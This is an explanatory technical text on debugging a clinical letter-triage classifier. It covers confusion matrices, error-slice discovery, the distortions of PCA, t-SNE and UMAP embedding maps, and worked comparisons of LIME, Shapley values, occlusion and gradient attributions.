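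Neo can leave the diagonal out of the colour scale or normalise the matrix by row or column. In a matrix for a model that recognises 13 kinds of element on phone screens, text and icons were so common that they dominated the colours. Normalising it showed that the model often confused selected checkboxes with icons.

For larger matrices, Neo groups classes into a hierarchy that the user can open and close. The hospital could start with medicine and surgery, then open medicine to see cardiology and respiratory medicine. Görtler and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Within a group of landscape classes, accuracy was 88% for shores, lower than for most of the others. When they opened the shores group, they saw that the model confused lakesides and seasides with sandbars and promontories, which were in a different branch of the hierarchy.

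Closing a group can also hide errors. If the model sends a cardiology letter to respiratory medicine, the matrix for medicine and surgery counts the prediction as correct. Neo needs a hierarchy, and Görtler and colleagues acknowledge that a flat list of more than 100 classes remains hard to display.

### Searching for slices automatically

Slice Finder can only use properties that are already in the data. The hospital has recorded the clinic for each letter, but probably not whether the letter mentions a symptom only to rule it out. *HiBug2* (2025), a paper on image models, describes two ways around this limit. One is to tag every example with new properties and then search for bad combinations. The other is to cluster the errors first and ask a person or a model to describe each cluster.

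For text, the second approach usually clusters embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together. *AIA²* (2026) combines embeddings with the model's predictions, because clusters based only on meaning ignore how the model behaved and clusters based only on predictions mix unrelated texts. Some methods work only with certain models. According to *CASPER* (2026), EDisa works only on classification with encoder-only models such as BERT. It would suit the clinic model but not a text generator.

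*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) instead uses a language model to label the first major error in each incorrect response. It then sorts these labels into a hierarchy of up to three levels. The result is easier to read than unnamed clusters, but each label is one model's interpretation of another model's answer.

A person can also guide the search. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise slices of online comments from the internal representations of Llama 3.1. The program requested labels for the comments whose membership in the slice was least certain. A few hundred labels were enough for slices such as comments about women or Christians, which tend to share vocabulary. Recognition of slices based on readers' reactions, such as "sad", improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels.

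The best result for the "disagree" reaction was 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels, about 2% of those available. This figure has the same weakness as the clinic model's 93%. If only 15% of the comments belonged to the slice, a classifier that put no comments in the slice would score 85%. People had already defined the slices, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would find an unknown problem.

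Even when the search finds a neat group of errors, people may draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs, asked them to describe where an object recognition model did badly, and then tested the descriptions on further photographs. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that kind of object.

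Of the 136 testable descriptions, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for groups found by the search method Domino, 49% for groups found by another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's share was significantly higher than the share for random errors. The participants were students looking at everyday photographs, so the percentages may not apply to clinicians reading letters.

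Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the search methods pick out the errors within a category and leave out many of the cases that the model got right. The physician could similarly read 20 missed letters about chest pain and wrongly conclude that the model fails on chest pain in general, if she never looked at the ones it caught. All three students who saw a group described the same problem for only a quarter of the groups from the search methods.

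## Reading embedding projections

An embedding projection can help the physician find errors that share a feature nobody has recorded. It plots each letter as a point, and letters that the model represents similarly tend to lie close together, so missed letters with something in common may form a group. But the projection leaves out most of the numbers the model uses to represent each letter, and the projection method can create groups that don't exist in the original representations.

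### One point for each letter

Base BERT represents each token as a list of 768 numbers at every layer, so a letter of 300 tokens has 300 lists per layer. To turn the letter into one point, the engineer chooses a layer and then reduces its 300 lists to one, a step called pooling. He can use the list for the special token that BERT places at the start of every text, or average the lists of all the tokens.

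The choice of layer affects what a projection shows. According to earlier research summarised in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025), the first layers turn tokens into concepts, the middle layers gradually build up features, and the last layers refine the output. A classifier's scores come almost directly from the last layer, so letters it labels urgent will differ there from letters it labels routine, whatever led to the predictions. A middle layer is a better place to look for what the missed letters have in common.

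Pooling can matter just as much. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives an extreme case from Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer and keeps a running summary of the text. The experiment compared ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between sentences was 0.9999 when the embedding was Mamba's final summary, but 0.453 when it was the average of the token outputs. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the model hardly distinguished the sentences.

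### PCA and the dimensions it drops

LIT can reduce the 768 numbers to three with either of two methods, PCA or UMAP. PCA (principal component analysis) looks for the directions in which the letters differ most. It subtracts the average embedding x̄ from each letter's embedding xᵢ and computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

The first component is the unit vector v that maximizes vᵀCv, the variance of the letters along v. The second component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If λₖ is the variance along component k, that component's share of the total variance is λₖ / (λ₁ + … + λ₇₆₈).

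A small example shows what can go wrong. Six letters have three numbers each, and the map has room for two.

| Letter | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| F | 0 | −4 | 0 |

Each column averages zero and no two columns are correlated, so the three principal components are the columns themselves. The squared entries in the columns sum to 50, 32 and 18, so the columns account for 50%, 32% and 18% of the variance. PCA keeps the first two, so the map accounts for 82%.

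Letters A and B are now at the same point on the map, (0, 0). In the full space, B is the letter farthest from A, at a distance of 6. E and F are 5 away from A, and C and D are about 5.8 away. The map therefore shows A's most distant letter as its nearest neighbour. If the third number recorded whether a letter reports chest pain or rules it out, PCA would have dropped the number the physician most needed, because it ranks directions by variance without considering their effect on the prediction.

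PCA, though, can shorten distances but never lengthen them, because it only drops components. Two letters that are far apart on a PCA map are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, but two that touch on the map could be any distance apart.

### How t-SNE and UMAP distort distances

UMAP and its older relative t-SNE give up on distances in general and try to keep near neighbours together. t-SNE starts from the probability that letter i would pick letter j as a neighbour,

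pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the letters in the full space and the sum covers every letter except i. The method combines the probabilities in both directions into one similarity pᵢⱼ for each pair. It then computes a comparable similarity qᵢⱼ from the distances on the map, and moves the points around to reduce

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Close neighbours have a large p, so separating them on the map raises this sum a lot. Distant letters have a p near zero, so the sum hardly depends on how far apart they end up, and the gap between two clusters therefore means little.

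Cluster size also means little. t-SNE sets the width σᵢ separately for each letter so that every letter has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses. The width is small where letters are crowded and large where they are sparse, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look alike on the map. UMAP's maps have much the same weaknesses. UMAP links each letter to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, then arranges the points to put linked letters close together and the others apart.

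Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that strongly clustered data and barely clustered data can produce exactly the same t-SNE map. This is because adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in the first formula by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Suppose letters in the same group are 1 apart and letters in different groups are 10 apart. After adding 10,000 to each squared distance, the distances are about 100.0 and 100.5. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can still draw them as two distinct clusters.

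Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its map was nearly indistinguishable from the original's. They constructed it deliberately, so it doesn't show how often ordinary data produce misleading maps. But they found t-SNE least stable when distances between points are nearly equal, as they often are in high-dimensional data. In one test, adding a single point at the centre of two clusters destroyed the clusters on the map.

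The proof covers only t-SNE. For UMAP, the evidence comes from comparisons and user studies, which Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) bring together in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. They conclude that both methods suit finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but that PCA is better for judging how far apart two clusters are, how dense they are, or how well two labelled classes separate. So if the physician wants to know how clearly the model separates urgent letters from routine ones, PCA is a better choice than UMAP.

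The two papers are hard to reconcile on outliers. A user study cited by Jeon and colleagues found t-SNE and UMAP the most effective methods for spotting them, but Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the rest, and they saw distant outliers disappear into clusters. Perhaps the methods reveal moderate outliers well and hide extreme ones. A letter that stands out on the map is worth checking, but a map without outliers doesn't prove that there are none among the letters.

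Misreadings are common even among specialists. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Many used these methods for unsuitable tasks, and 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The researchers also interviewed 12 regular users and 8 experts, and they attribute the misuse to limited knowledge of the methods. They argue that academic warnings have had little effect, since the misuse continued after well-known guides appeared.

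A tool that finds clusters automatically can add to the problem. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents Apple's open-source tool for mapping millions of points, with linked charts, a data table and a search for similar items. The tool finds and labels clusters based on the density of points on the flat map, so any false cluster that UMAP produces gets a label too. The paper reports speed tests but no user study. The tool normally computes embeddings with a separate model, so the map describes the letters, not how the clinic model represents them. To map the clinic model, the engineer would have to compute the positions himself and load them.

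### Looking for a cluster of errors

The physician can now use the map on the 1,000 letters, starting with a middle layer.

She first colours the points by true label. If the urgent letters gather in one region, that layer probably holds some information about urgency. Before accepting this, she should colour the same map by clinic. If the same regions appear, they may reflect each clinic's letter template. Urgent letters that look scattered could still separate in a dimension the map dropped, so that result is also inconclusive.

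*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) clearly shows the effect of a text's origin on an embedding projection. In a UMAP map of 624,712 sentences from four sources, including Quora questions and novels, the sentences clustered neatly by source. A simple classifier trained on the full embeddings could also tell most of the sources apart, so the clusters were not an artefact of UMAP. They reflected where the sentences came from more than any single topic.

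A map that shows familiar groups also encourages readers to trust unfamiliar ones too much. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Researchers often used one map both to confirm what they already knew and to suggest new hypotheses, and misinterpretation was common. Even if the physician sees the urgent letters where she expected them, a cluster of errors elsewhere on the map may not be real.

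Next she colours the points by predicted label and looks for letters whose colour has changed. Suppose the model missed 18 of the 25 urgent letters in one cluster, or 72%, compared with 40% of all urgent letters. A cluster with 10 missed out of 25 would be no worse than average, even if it looked striking on the screen. To check her visual judgement, she can shuffle the "missed" marks at random among the 100 urgent letters and draw several maps. If she can't tell the real map from the shuffled ones, the cluster is not good evidence.

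She then selects the cluster, checks its metrics and reads the letters. People find patterns easily at this stage. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed pairs of annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and one of them did in another 11, so on average a single annotator saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets. The engineer should mix random sets of urgent letters in with the cluster. If the physician finds "atypical symptoms" in those as well, that pattern probably doesn't explain the cluster.

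A pattern can also hold in only one collection of texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that gave the highest values for single numbers in BERT's embeddings. For one number, the top Quora sentences were questions about what songs meant, while the top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages were mostly about dated historical events. Letters from another hospital would test the physician's explanation better than more letters from the same one.

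If the explanation still holds, she repeats the search with PCA, with other layers, and with UMAP started from a different random seed. A cluster that breaks up under a new seed is probably an artifact of UMAP. Its absence at another layer is weaker evidence against it, since the model may represent the underlying feature only in some layers. PCA may also miss a real cluster if the feature accounts for little of the variance.

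Stable projections can also mislead. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that on some datasets the clusters and outliers changed from run to run, while on others the maps were extremely stable even though they had fitted noise. The paper also cites criticism of a UMAP map from a project to sequence the genomes of a million US volunteers. The map, coloured by self-reported race, showed apparently well-defined groups that were, according to the paper, an artefact of the method.

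The best check uses all 768 numbers instead of the map. For each of the 40 missed letters, the engineer finds the 10 nearest urgent letters and counts how many of those the model also missed. If the errors were spread at random, the share would be about 39%, because 39 of the other 99 urgent letters are misses. A share near 39% means the errors don't cluster in general, but the 18 letters could still form one small group, so he should count their neighbours separately. The test is worthless at the last layer, where missed letters will be near each other simply because the model called them all routine.

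### When a few dimensions dominate

A search in the full space also has a weakness, because a few of the 768 dimensions can outweigh all the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens in four transformers, including BERT and GPT-2. In the later layers, one to five dimensions largely determined which tokens were similar. When they removed one dimension from BERT's layer 11, the new similarities accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. They found similar results for straight-line distance.

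The dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' output, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. The dominant dimensions may still be useful to the model, as *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links such dimensions to a tendency to predict frequent tokens. But a physician looking for similar letters doesn't want to match them on that tendency.

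Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the embeddings by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The similarities then agreed better with human judgements of how alike two words are. The engineer can standardise the embeddings in one line of code before either the neighbour search or PCA. But this gives dimensions that contain mostly noise the same weight as the rest, so he should compare the results with and without it.

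In some newer models the imbalance is much larger. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance between tokens in the middle layers of ten models. The cause was a few enormous values, often at the first token of the text. Leaving out that token reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

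A high share of explained variance doesn't guarantee a good map. Delisle and Tan trained a method to reconstruct Qwen's internal values, and it captured 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside the first component. If a PCA map explains 98% of the variance, the engineer should check how much of that comes from one component and which tokens produce it.

Not every model has this problem. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest single dimension held about 9% of the variance on average. This isn't directly comparable with figures for principal components, because one component can combine several dimensions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components covered 50% to 90% of the variance in some middle layers, while models such as Llama-3-8B needed hundreds.

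Pooling can create a false pattern when the first token's vector is very large. Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 in one dimension where the other tokens have values near zero. The average in that dimension would be about 10 for a letter of 100 tokens and about 2 for a letter of 500, so the main axis of the map would mostly show letter length. Colouring the points by letter length would expose this. Ning and colleagues also suggest scaling vectors to the same magnitude before mapping them, so that a few very large ones don't hide the structure among the rest. This would help with the false pattern only if the token vectors were scaled before they were averaged.

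Some distances in a projection have no effect on the model. An attention head computes two vectors for each token, a query and a key, and compares queries with keys to set the attention weights. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) maps these vectors, and on some of its maps the queries and keys formed two separate clouds. Adding the same vector to every key can bring the clouds together without changing any attention weight, so the gap did not affect what the head did.

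### Searching the training data for the source of an error

Neighbour search can also start from a single mistake, without using the map. Tenney and colleagues demonstrated this in LIT by using T5, a text-generation model, to summarise news articles. They used the Scalar Plot to pick an example with a middling ROUGE score, which measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference. The summary contained "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain", which was factually and grammatically wrong.

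LIT's view of token probabilities showed that T5 had given "by" a probability of 28.7% at that point. To find out why, Tenney and colleagues searched the training data for examples with similar embeddings in T5's decoder, the part of the model that writes the output. An engineer has to build an index of these embeddings beforehand. The search is approximate, so it is fast enough to run with one click but can miss a few true neighbours.

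The search returned the 25 nearest training examples, which contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" 3 times. Tenney and colleagues took this to suggest that T5 had learned from training a strong bias towards the mistaken phrase.

The explanation is plausible, since a model trained on many texts that use "former" and "captain" in similar contexts may well produce them together. But the counts have no baseline. Articles close to a summary about a cricket captain would probably contain "captain" whether or not they caused the error. The 34 mentions could also come from a few articles, and the phrase nearest to the mistake, "replaced by", appeared only three times. The 28.7% applies to "by" alone, so it doesn't show how likely T5 was to generate "former captain" next.

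A fair comparison would run the same search on a similar cricket summary that T5 got right. If those 25 neighbours contained "captain" and "former" about as often, the counts would show little more than that the search finds articles about cricket. Even a clear difference would not show whether the examples had influenced the model or merely resembled its output. Testing that would require retraining T5 without them to see whether the mistake disappeared. It might not, because many other articles contain the same words.

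## Explaining one prediction with LIME and other perturbation methods

To find out why the model labelled one urgent letter routine, the physician can alter that letter in many small ways and see how the prediction changes. Perturbation methods automate this. The best known is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016.

### How LIME scores words

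The standard software is a Python package, also named lime. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how it processes text. For a letter with 200 distinct words, the steps are as follows.

1. Make thousands of copies of the letter and remove a random set of words from each. The package first picks how many words to remove, with every number from 1 to 200 equally likely, and then picks the words. If it picks "pain", it removes every occurrence.
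2. Run the model on each copy and record the probability of urgent.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is lower the more words the copy has lost.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the words that remain.
5. Show the user the words with the largest coefficients.

The fit in step 4 chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

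Here yᵢ is the model's output for copy i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if that copy still contains word j and 0 if it doesn't. The last term penalises large coefficients, but it has little effect when there are thousands of copies and a few dozen words.

The weight πᵢ comes from a formula called the proximity kernel:

πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2ν²)

Dᵢ is one minus the cosine similarity between the copy and the original, where each text is a list of ones and zeros marking which words are present. If the copy has lost a share r of the words, Dᵢ equals 1 − √(1 − r). The kernel width ν controls how quickly the weight falls as Dᵢ grows. Its default is 0.25, which the package lists as 25 because it multiplies distances by 100. At that width, the weight is 0.98 for a copy that has lost 10% of its words, 0.50 for one that has lost half, and 0.02 for one that has lost 90%.

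So LIME is less local than its name suggests. A copy of a letter with half its words missing is hardly the same letter, but it still gets half the weight of an intact one. In the weighted average, copies of a long letter are missing about 30% of their words. The weight also depends only on how many words are missing, so a copy without "the" gets the same weight as a copy without "no", even though removing "no" may reverse the meaning.

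If "breathlessness" gets a coefficient of +0.12, keeping the word adds 12 percentage points to the probability of "urgent" in LIME's linear approximation. LIME can only score words that are in the letter. If the model failed to mark a letter as urgent because the clinician wrote "crushing sensation" and never "pain", LIME will not show that the absence of "pain" was the reason.

### Settings that change the result

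LIT lets the user set the number of copies, the kernel width, the mask token, the random seed, and the output field and class to explain. LIT's tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* lists these settings but not their default values, so the engineer should copy the values from the interface whenever he saves a result.

The lime package makes 5,000 copies by default, as does ELI5, another Python implementation. The library ferret makes up to 5,000, and Interpreto makes 100. At 500 copies a second, the clinic model would process 5,000 copies in ten seconds, and the copies for all 40 missed letters in less than seven minutes.

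Interpreto's defaults make more sense for a single sentence than for a long letter. A hundred copies are too few to score each word in a 200-word letter, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the 100 results perfectly, and the penalty or some other rule in the software determines which set the physician sees. Interpreto also changes each word with a probability of one half, so nearly every copy of that letter lacks between 43% and 57% of its words.

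Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose LIME's kernel width. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The physician shouldn't draw a conclusion from the sign of a word's coefficient if that sign depends on the width.

A perturbation method can remove a word by deleting it or by replacing it with a mask token. Deleting "chest" from "no chest pain" leaves "no pain", which still makes sense but means something different. Masking "chest" marks where a word is missing. The model receives a different text in each case, so the two methods can give different scores. By default, ferret uses masking.

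LIT's version of LIME splits the text at spaces and punctuation, whereas its gradient methods use the model's own tokens. If the tokenizer cuts "breathlessness" into three pieces, the word gets one LIME score and three gradient scores. Poché and colleagues made whole words the default in Interpreto, but users can choose tokens or sentences instead. Sentences are a good place to start for a long letter, because 15 sentences need far fewer perturbed copies than 200 words.

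With two classes, explaining "routine" instead of "urgent" only reverses the signs of the weights, because the two probabilities add up to one. If the model sorted letters into 60 specialties, the explanation for cardiology could differ completely from the one for respiratory medicine.

A perturbation method can explain either a class's probability or its logit, the raw score before softmax. In a two-class model, the logit for urgent minus the logit for routine is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of urgent. On that scale, a fall in p from 0.98 to 0.95 is about as large as a fall from 0.72 to 0.50. Logits therefore show changes in very confident predictions that barely affect the probability. Interpreto uses logits by default because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all classes, so a word can raise the probability of urgent just by lowering the logit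 for routine.

### A worked example with three words

Suppose the clinic model is given a note that contains only "no chest pain". Keeping or removing each of the three words gives only eight versions of the note, so the engineer can run all of them instead of a random sample.

| Text | Probability of urgent |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.10 |
| no | 0.10 |
| chest | 0.20 |
| pain | 0.40 |
| no chest | 0.20 |
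| no pain | 0.10 |
| chest pain | 0.90 |
| no chest pain | 0.20 |

The model handles the negation well. It gives "chest pain" 0.90 and "no chest pain" only 0.20.

The simplest version of LIME fits a linear model to all eight texts with equal weights. In this balanced case, each coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average without it. The four texts with "pain" average 0.40 and the four without it average 0.15, so "pain" gets +0.25. In the same way, "chest" gets +0.20 and "no" gets −0.25. The intercept is 0.175, and the fitted model is

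0.175 − 0.25 × no + 0.20 × chest + 0.25 × pain

The fit predicts 0.375 for the full note, but the model outputs 0.20. The fit explains 64% of the variance across the eight texts (R-squared = 0.64).

Another option is to remove one word at a time from the full note. Without "no", the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.90, so "no" gets a score of −0.70. Without "chest", it falls to 0.10, so "chest" gets +0.10. Without "pain", it stays at 0.20, so "pain" gets 0.

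Shapley values, the method behind the SHAP library, start from the empty text and add the words in every possible order. Each word's score is the average change when it arrives. For "pain", the six orders give these changes:

- In two orders "pain" comes first, and the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.40, a change of +0.30.
- In one order it comes after "no" alone, and the probability stays at 0.10.
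- In one order it comes after "chest" alone, and the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.90, a change of +0.70.
- In two orders it comes last, and the probability stays at 0.20.

The average is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.70 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 0.217. The same calculation gives −0.283 for "no" and +0.167 for "chest". The three scores add up to 0.10, exactly the difference between the full note and the empty text.

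The lime package would give yet another answer, because it doesn't weight the eight texts equally. The second row below shows its result with the default sampling and kernel, and enough copies to average out the randomness.

| Calculation | no | chest | pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, equal weights | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Linear fit, lime package's defaults | −0.25 | +0.39 | +0.36 |
| Removing one word at a time | −0.70 | +0.10 | 0 |
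| Shapley values | −0.283 | +0.167 | +0.217 |

These calculations are all correct, but they differ because the words interact. "Pain" adds 0.70 when it joins "chest", but nothing when "no" is already there. A single score per word can't express that, so each method summarises the effects differently.

Removing one word at a time shows how the model's output for this note changes without that word. Shapley values divide the difference between the model's outputs for the note and for an empty text among the words. A linear fit gives each word's average effect across the perturbed copies, which depends on how much weight each copy gets.

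The choice matters to the physician. Deleting "pain" from this note would not change the prediction, but if she sees +0.25 for the word, she may think that the model reacts to it and overlooks the negation.

The package's default fit has an R-squared of 0.86 on its weighted copies, much better than 0.64. But it predicts 0.57 for the full note, where the clinic model's output is 0.20. The full note is only one of 5,000 samples, so the fit can miss the prediction it is supposed to explain and still have a high R-squared. The engineer should always compare the linear model's prediction for the full note with the clinic model's, which takes almost no work.

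Adding terms for pairs of words would capture much of the interaction. A three-word text has only three pairs, but a 200-word text has 19,900, and the explanation would no longer be easy to read.

### Occlusion, KernelSHAP and gradients

Occlusion removes or masks one word at a time. A letter of 200 distinct words needs 201 runs of the model, one for the original and one for each word. The result is easy to understand and involves no randomness, but occlusion can miss words that duplicate each other. If a letter contains both "dyspnoea" and "breathlessness", and either is enough for the model to classify it as urgent, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

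KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but with different weights. For a text of d words, a copy that keeps k of them has the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d. The weight is infinite for the empty and full texts, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. For "no chest pain", the six texts in between all get a weight of 1/3, and the fit reproduces the Shapley values above.

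Calculating Shapley values exactly for 200 words would take 2²⁰⁰ runs of the model, so KernelSHAP uses a sample of copies, and its scores also vary each time it is used. It suits questions about how to divide up a prediction, such as when the physician wants to know how much of the probability comes from the symptoms and how much from the clinic's letterhead. PAIR restricts LIT's version to models whose inputs are all categories or numbers, so the engineer would need a library such as SHAP or Interpreto for the letters.

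Gradient times input needs no altered texts. It multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding:

sⱼ = xⱼ · ∇ⱼf(x)

Gradient times input takes one run of the model plus one gradient calculation, so the engineer can score all 1,000 letters quickly. But a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. For example, a model might have a single input x and an output that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though reducing x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation, and LIT's tutorial warns that there is no simple way to distinguish a saturated token from an irrelevant one.

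Integrated gradients avoids the problem because its average covers the whole straight path from the baseline b, usually a list of zeros, to the real embedding:

sⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ⱼf(b + α(x − b)) dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and zero for the rest. The average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives 1, the full change in output. The scores for all tokens should add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. If they don't, the engineer needs more steps along the path. LIT allows 5 to 100 steps.

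| Method | What the model must provide | Runs for a letter of 200 distinct words | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | 201 | To find single words that the prediction depends on |
| LIME | Outputs | 100 to 5,000, depending on the software's default | To see average effects over many combinations of words |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | Usually hundreds or thousands | To divide the prediction among the words |
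| Gradient times input | Embeddings and gradients | 1, with gradients | To scan many letters quickly |
| Integrated gradients | Embeddings, gradients, and a way to feed in altered embeddings | 5 to 100 in LIT, with gradients | To get signed scores when saturation is likely |

The methods can disagree even about whether a word supports or opposes a prediction. In an example from LIT's tutorial, a model correctly classifies a review of an actress's performance as negative. Integrated gradients gave "actress" and "her" positive scores, as if they supported that classification, while LIME gave them small negative scores. When the developers changed the words to "actor" and "his", the model's confidence stayed about the same. For that sentence, the edit was more informative than either set of scores, but it couldn't show whether each word's score should be positive or negative, because the developers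 changed both words at once.

### What the theory of LIME guarantees

Mardaoui and Garreau examined whether LIME gives sensible explanations for models so simple that the right explanation is obvious. They first proved that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of perturbed copies of the text grows, and derived a formula for those values.

With a very large kernel width and a long text, LIME's coefficient for a word is roughly proportional to the difference between the model's average output when that word is present and the typical average when other words are present. If the model only checks whether one word is there, that word's coefficient is one and the others are zero. For a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything", LIME gave those three words clearly higher scores than the rest, with the highest for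 "food".

For a linear model, a word's LIME coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient in the model and its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. The LIME coefficient therefore reflects both how strongly the word affects the model's output and how prominent it is in the text, as a useful explanation should.

If a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, its LIME coefficients are approximately the sum of theirs. The result therefore extends to random forests, which average many trees. A transformer such as BERT isn't a sum of small trees or linear models, so the proofs for simple models don't show that LIME works for the clinic model. They do rule out the possibility that LIME fails even when the answer is obvious.

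The guarantee that the coefficients settle is also much weaker than it sounds. The number of copies it requires grows with

d⁹ × e^(10/ν²)

where d is the number of distinct words. For 30 words and the default width, this is more than 10⁸⁰. Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that the requirement becomes unreasonable for long texts or small widths. Their experiments are more reassuring. They ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 copies on texts of 29 and 35 distinct words, and the results closely matched their predictions. So the number in the proof is far too pessimistic for short texts and simple models, but it doesn't tell the engineer how many copies a real letter needs.

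### Running LIME again on the same letter

Because LIME picks the copies at random, a second run can give different scores. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured how much the results change for three classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on three text datasets. They compared the highest-scoring words from two runs on the same text. They also edited each text to change the explanation as much as possible without changing the prediction.

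| Texts | Average length | Top words compared | Still at the top in a second run | Still at the top after deliberate edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 tokens | 5 | 82–83% | 72–75% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 tokens | 3 | 76–88% | 67–74% |
| Short texts for detecting gender bias | 11 tokens | 2 | 87–93% | 71–78% |

Clinic letters are closest in length to the film reviews. With 4,500 perturbed copies per explanation, an average of nearly one of the top five words for the reviews changed between runs on the same text and model. Using fewer copies should make the explanations vary more.

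Burger and colleagues also varied the number of copies between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared the explanations with those from 5,000 copies. On a scale where 100% means identical, the average similarity was 84% for the symptom descriptions and 71.5% for the film reviews. Extra copies made little difference beyond a certain number, but the film review results were sensitive to small changes in the number of copies below about 4,000.

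An earlier text study had used only 500 copies, and Burger and colleagues argue that it greatly overestimated LIME's instability as a result.

The same weakness appears with other kinds of data. *S-LIME* (2021) used LIME to explain one prediction from a breast cancer dataset 100 times, with 1,000 samples each time, and only three features consistently appeared in the top five. The paper proposes a method that keeps adding samples until the selection is stable. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's explanations of image classifiers often changed with the random seed. Many variants of LIME now try to fix such problems, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts them by what they change and which problem they address.

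Setting a fixed seed in LIT gives the physician the same random copies every time, which makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. A better approach is to run LIME with five different seeds and keep the words that score highly in all five runs. If "follow-up" is among the top five words in only two runs, she can ignore it or ask for more copies. Four times as many copies should roughly halve the random variation.

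### Small edits to the letter

The last column of the table above comes from XAIFooler, Burger and colleagues' program for finding edits that disrupt an explanation. It keeps the top-scoring words and replaces others with near-synonyms, one at a time. It accepts a replacement if the new explanation is less like the original, the predicted class stays the same and the text's meaning stays close enough. It can replace up to 10% of the words, or three in a short text.

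In one description of a skin rash and joint pain, XAIFooler changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The word "joint" fell from third place to eleventh in the explanation, but the model's diagnosis did not change. A clinician would consider the two versions identical and expect the same explanation for both.

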